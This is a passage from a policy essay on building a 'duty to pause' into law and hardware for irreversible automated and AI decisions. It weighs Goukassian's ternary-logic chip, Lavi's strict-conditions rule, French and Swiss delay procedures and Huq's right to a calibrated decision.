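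After the second freeze, *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) returned to the question of who controls upgrades. That freeze also showed that the council's power extends to votes. The 74.6 million ARB that the council took from the Binance thief amount to almost half the minimum quorum for changing the constitution. Taking them was sensible, because the thief could have voted with them or sold them. But the council could use the same method to take anyone else's tokens, including those of people about to vote to abolish it.

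## Proposals for a constitutional duty to pause

Arbitrum's software delays a winning majority's decision, but nine council members can bypass the delay. Two independent researchers have made related proposals. Lev Goukassian proposes building a delay into computer chips so that nobody can bypass it, and Gadi Lavi proposes a rule for deciding which automated actions may go ahead. Both describe in detail how an action would be held back, but leave open who should judge it before it goes ahead. The French and Swiss constitutions already specify who judges new laws before they take effect.

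### A chip that waits for a log entry

*A Ternary Logic Hardware Proposal for Democratic AI Governance* (Goukassian, 2026) starts from the premise that any rule gives way if enough pressure falls on the people who apply it. One of its examples is Google, which dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025 and signed a classified defence contract a year later. The paper's case for hardware is that officials cannot put pressure on a circuit as they can by replacing a regulator or threatening a company.

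In this design, an AI system runs on ordinary chips and proposes actions. A separate chip decides whether each action goes ahead, and it has three states:

- Proceed (+1): the action meets the required conditions and goes ahead.
- Epistemic Hold (0): the chip has not yet verified the conditions, so the action waits.
- Refuse (−1): the action falls outside the permitted limits.

Goukassian thinks that a gate with only "yes" and "no" is vulnerable to anyone who sets a deadline and argues that refusing would do more harm. A chip in the hold state does not weigh arguments. If an official ordered surveillance of someone's phone, the chip would work like this:

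1. The AI system proposes to start the surveillance, and the chip holds the action.
2. A separate "audit lane" records the order and who authorised it. It also computes a digital fingerprint that depends on the earlier entries, so nobody can quietly alter the record later.
3. Once the audit lane confirms that the entry is complete, the gate opens and the surveillance begins.

Goukassian has also published a more technical version under the same title, which writes the rule, "No Log = No Action", in temporal logic:

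G(execute → P(escrow_recorded ∧ auditable))

G means "at all times" and P means "at some earlier time", so the formula means that no action may happen unless an auditable record of it already exists.

A hold does not need a three-state chip. Arbitrum's waiting periods and Railway's 48-hour window both run on ordinary computers, which block an action until a condition is met. Goukassian objects that imitating three-state logic on ordinary chips takes about 15 times the energy and five times as long. The extra energy and time might matter for billions of actions a day, but hardly for demolitions or deportations.

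### What a log entry proves

The formula does not mention review. An order to monitor a journalist satisfies it as soon as the record exists, even if no judge has seen the order. The record could help a court or a newspaper expose the abuse, but only after the surveillance has happened. Officials who know they could be exposed may behave better. Goukassian compares the chip to habeas corpus, which forces a jailer to bring a prisoner before a court. The court then decides whether the detention is lawful, whereas the chip lets an action proceed without anyone reviewing it.

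An engineer could add a third condition, "approved", to the formula. The chip would then check for a digital signature, which shows who approved the order but not whether that person read it.

The hold is also far too short for anyone to deliberate. It lasts 300 to 500 milliseconds, and most people need about 250 to press a button when a light comes on. A faster log would make the hold even shorter. *Ternary Moral Logic*, Goukassian's sister framework for the ethics of AI systems, allows 120 milliseconds in total: 50 for the fingerprint, 20 for a signature and 50 for storage.

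The sister framework does allow up to 30 seconds when a request is ambiguous and needs human review. *Ternary Logic (TL)*, the guide to the project's code, similarly describes software that can refer a decision to people when it finds too much uncertainty. This hold would be more useful, but it depends on the software detecting that uncertainty. Michigan's MiDAS would have let most of its false fraud findings through, because it did not treat averaging people's wages as a source of uncertainty.

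Goukassian gives conflicting accounts of whether logging blocks an action. The technical version says that "neither lane blocks the other", then says in the next sentence that the gate stays shut until the log is complete. The AI system may keep computing while its action waits, but then the 2-millisecond limit on the execution lane cannot include the wait. The sister framework describes its pause as "never halting execution", which would make the pause only a note in the record, but elsewhere requires the system to halt if there is no log.

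The two versions of the proposal also differ on when the gate opens. The chip would store its state as the electrical resistance of a tantalum oxide cell. In the technical version, 1,000 to 10,000 ohms means "proceed" and 100,000 to 1 million ohms means "hold". Goukassian's April version gives the same meanings in a table, but its gate opens only for a reading in the "hold" range. A reading of 500,000 ohms would therefore stop a missile strike under the technical version but release it under the April version.

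### What exists so far

Goukassian's projects include sample code, but the chip is only a specification. He expects the first one 12 months after a government makes such chips compulsory, which no government has done. Manufacturers have put similar memory into older kinds of chip. According to his figures, cells in the "proceed" and "refuse" states have kept their values for more than ten years at 85°C, but the figure for the "hold" state, which the whole design depends on, is a projection. He estimates that each chip would cost $15,000 to $25,000 more than a software alternative and that makers would need to sell about 6,700 a year to break even. At that volume, buyers would have to pay an extra $100 million to $170 million a year in total.

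The journal *AI and Ethics* published Goukassian's article "Auditable AI" in December 2025. He says the article set out a framework for tracing an AI system's ethical decisions and that the hardware specification followed from that work, so the article's peer review is not evidence that the chip would work. He also says the journal accepted a second article in April 2026, but the archive record he cites for it holds a technical note with a different title, *Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate* (2026). The note's abstract describes an analysis of project documents and circuit research, not a test of a finished chip.

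Goukassian himself raises the most serious problem, which is that an official whose order is blocked by the chip can give the same order to an ordinary computer. He would therefore require certified chips in all federal AI contracts and, eventually, by treaty. But governments can repeal procurement laws and leave treaties, so the chip would depend on the kind of protection he considers unreliable. The chip would still make casual abuse harder, since an official could not bypass it by telephoning an engineer.

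The design also has no emergency exception. If the log fails, the system takes no action, which is the right default for a missile but the wrong one for software that closes a leaking gas valve. Goukassian replies that a record is most needed when a half-second delay kills people, but this does not address a log that is out of order for an hour.

### Conditions that a high score cannot outweigh

Many automated systems combine evidence into a score and act when the score passes a threshold, so strong evidence on one point can make up for missing evidence on another. To prevent this, Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule under which an action may go ahead only if it meets every required condition. If it fails one, the system waits, asks for information or passes the case to someone else.

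Lavi's example is an online platform whose AI system wants to disable an account. Suppose the platform sets three conditions, each worth 1 if the action meets it and 0 if not:

- C₁: the platform's rules allow it to disable an account for the suspected behaviour.
- C₂: someone has checked that the account holder, not a hacker, was responsible.
- C₃: the platform can restore the account and its contents later.

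If nobody has made the check in C₂, the result is

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0

and the account stays open. A scoring system that gave the conditions weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would calculate

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8

and would disable the account if its threshold were 0.7. Under Lavi's rule, the platform would first have to contact the account holder or look for signs of a break-in.

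Lavi proves that a weighted score can guarantee this protection only if it becomes a set of strict conditions. In the example, raising the threshold to 1 would do that. The result is nearly true by definition, but the rule is useful. If Australia's benefits software had treated an official's review of the job seeker's circumstances as a strict condition, it could not have cancelled payments without one.

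Strict conditions still require judgement, because many of them contain a threshold. If a platform defines "sufficient evidence" as 90% confidence from its AI system, the decision again depends on the score. Every additional condition also blocks some justified actions, which might include a family's first welfare payment. If each check correctly passes 95% of justified actions and the checks make independent mistakes, three checks together pass 86% and ten pass only 60%.

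Lavi leaves the conditions to each field and does not say how to choose them. The platform could therefore choose conditions it always meets, such as "our system has flagged this account". An action would then count as "legitimate" because the platform had followed its own list, even though its users had no say in the list.

### How France and Switzerland delay new laws

The French and Swiss constitutions name the people who can delay a law and fix how the delay ends.

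| | French referral to the Constitutional Council | Swiss optional referendum | Swiss urgent act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president, the prime minister, the president of either chamber, or 60 members of either chamber | 50,000 voters or eight cantons, within 100 days of publication | A majority of all members of each chamber declares that the law cannot wait |
| Duration | Up to one month | 100 days, or until the vote if there is one | No delay, but the act must have an end date |
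| Default | If the Council is late, the law presumably stays on hold | If too few people object, the law goes ahead | If opponents force a vote on an act meant to last more than a year, it expires after one year unless voters have approved it |
| Emergencies | The government can shorten the month to eight days | Parliament can declare the act urgent | This is the emergency procedure |

In France, sixty deputies can refer a law to the Constitutional Council after parliament has passed it and before the president signs it. Sixty is about a tenth of the National Assembly, so the opposition can usually delay the signing without help from the majority. Organic laws, which regulate the institutions of the state, go to the Council automatically. The law raising the retirement age from 62 to 64 cleared parliament on 20 March 2023. On 14 April the Council upheld the higher age and struck out six other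 provisions, and President Emmanuel Macron signed the rest within hours. The Council can also rule much faster, as it did in May 2020, when it decided on an extension of the Covid-19 emergency two days after parliament had passed it.

Swiss voters can reject a law for any reason, whereas the French Council considers only whether it is constitutional. In September 2019 the Swiss parliament passed a law that would have let private companies issue official electronic identities. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in March 2021 about 64% of voters rejected the law. It never took effect, so nobody had to withdraw identities that people were already using.

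The Swiss parliament passed the Covid-19 Act under its urgent procedure on 25 September 2020, and the act took effect the next day. Opponents forced a vote, and about 60% of voters approved the act in June 2021. Without their approval, it would have expired on 25 September 2021. This is a better rule for emergencies than leaving a measure in force until someone repeals it, because the government has to win support for keeping it. An AI shutdown order or a freeze on an Arbitrum account could work the same way.

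When an urgent law expires, that does not undo what officials did under it, such as demolishing houses. Parliaments also pass few enough laws for judges or voters to consider them one by one, while an agency's software may make thousands of decisions in a day. A constitutional duty to pause individual decisions would therefore need many more reviewers or a much narrower scope.

### Whether the duty belongs in a constitution

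Entrenching a rule means putting it in a constitution, where an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. The main argument for entrenching a duty to pause is that ordinary laws offer weak protection to people whom a majority dislikes or ignores. By ordinary statute, Germany's parliament ended the automatic suspension of cuts to job seekers' basic benefit, and Britain replaced its restriction on automated decisions with a more permissive rule. Welfare claimants are rarely numerous enough to stop such changes, and foreigners facing expulsion usually cannot vote.

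Entrenchment also helps officials resist pressure from the government, because "the constitution forbids it" is a stronger objection than a personal one, particularly if a court will agree. Entrenchment doesn't make a protection permanent, though. Germany restricted suspension for asylum seekers in 1993 by amending its constitution, which took a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The first objection to a constitutional duty to pause is that constitutions are hard to amend. American exchanges needed only the SEC's approval to replace their outdated 250-point threshold for trading halts. If the threshold had been in the Constitution, Congress and three-quarters of the states would have had to agree to the change. A constitution should therefore not contain response times or risk scores, which are likely to become outdated even faster.

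If a constitutional duty to pause is worded generally, judges decide what it means, as Justice Hugo Black complained in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. "Irreversible" would give them particularly wide discretion, because almost every decision has some effect that nobody can undo, such as a day in prison or a missed holiday. But an agency could argue just as plausibly that stopping benefits is reversible, because it can pay the arrears later.

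A duty to pause favours whoever benefits from the status quo. A factory owner could use it to delay an order to stop polluting a river, and an AI company could claim that shutting down its model would irreversibly harm its customers. Courts would then have to compare irreversible harms on both sides, as they already do with interim orders.

Putting the principle in the constitution and the numbers in a statute, roughly as Germany already does, would answer some of these objections. The legislature would write the rules, and judges would check whether those rules gave people a real chance of getting a hold in time, which would still leave judges considerable power.

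### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers would go further and give people a right to have a human make the decision. The law professor Aziz Huq considered four justifications for such a right: that humans are more accurate, that people deserve to take part and hear reasons, that official decisions should be reasoned and individual, and that automation harms others. He concluded that none of them supports a general right. According to *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, Huq argues that humans make mistakes too, and that there is no reason to prefer human mistakes unless those of machines are harder to correct. He accepts that people may do better at some decisions.

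He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration usually means that predictions match results. If software gives each of 1,000 claimants a 20% risk of fraud, about 200 of them should turn out to have committed it. A claimant could challenge a badly calibrated system but could not demand that a person decide the case.

Individual appeals can increase the number of wrong decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which most appeals against school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Suppose software grades 1,000 pupils and gets 50 wrong. A hundred parents appeal, ten of them rightly. If the reviewers correct eight of those ten grades but wrongly raise 20 of the other 90, there will be 62 wrong grades instead of 50.

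Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the broader argument that governments should automate because humans are flawed. They argue that algorithms rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes what is being decided. For example, MiDAS was used to detect fraud but could not assess intent. Better calibration would not have helped much if the system was measuring something other than fraud.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) raises another difficulty for Huq. Every rule based on data misjudges some people through no fault of their own, and a small change in the data can change which people it misjudges. Good average performance is therefore not enough reason to assume the rule suits a particular person when the risk of harm is high.

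These replies justify individual attention, but not necessarily a human decision in every case. Like Green, Solove and Matsumi think that people often review algorithmic output badly. If Huq is right about accuracy, a clause requiring a human signature might make some decisions worse. But calibration improves a system over many decisions, and a person the state has wrongly deported gains little from better predictions next year. For irreversible acts, a right to an independent check before the act is safer, and the check should use whichever method has the best measured record of catching that kind of mistake.

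### What a clause would have to specify

A workable clause, together with the statute that fills in the numbers, would have to settle at least these points:

1. Which acts it covers. "Irreversible" needs a test, such as whether the authority could restore the person's position within a month. The legislature could add a list that includes demolition, expulsion and the permanent deletion of records.
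2. Whom it binds. A clause limited to public authorities would not protect someone whose bank closes an account.
3. What starts the pause. It should be automatic for the gravest acts, because many people never object, as happened in Michigan.
4. Who checks, and what. The reviewer should have had no part in the decision, must be able to stop it, and should look at evidence the software did not have. A record that someone opened the file is not enough.
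5. How long the pause lasts. The statute should set a normal limit and say who can extend it.
6. What happens if the reviewer is late. An authority that wants to take something away should have to keep waiting. Where the delay itself does the harm, as with a first welfare payment, the person should receive provisional help.
7. Who can skip the pause in an emergency. That official should have to give written reasons, choose a reversible measure if one would work, and obtain a court's confirmation within days. The state should compensate people if the official was wrong.
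8. Who reviews the rules. The authority should publish how many errors its reviewers catch, and the legislature should reconsider the limits at fixed intervals.

Suppose a city's software lists a house as close to collapse. Normally the owner would receive a notice, and an engineer from outside the department would have 30 days to inspect the building. If the engineer did not come, the city could not demolish the house. If cracks appeared overnight, the city could move the family out and close the street immediately, since it can reverse both measures. It could demolish the house without waiting only if an engineer at the site confirmed that supports would not hold it.
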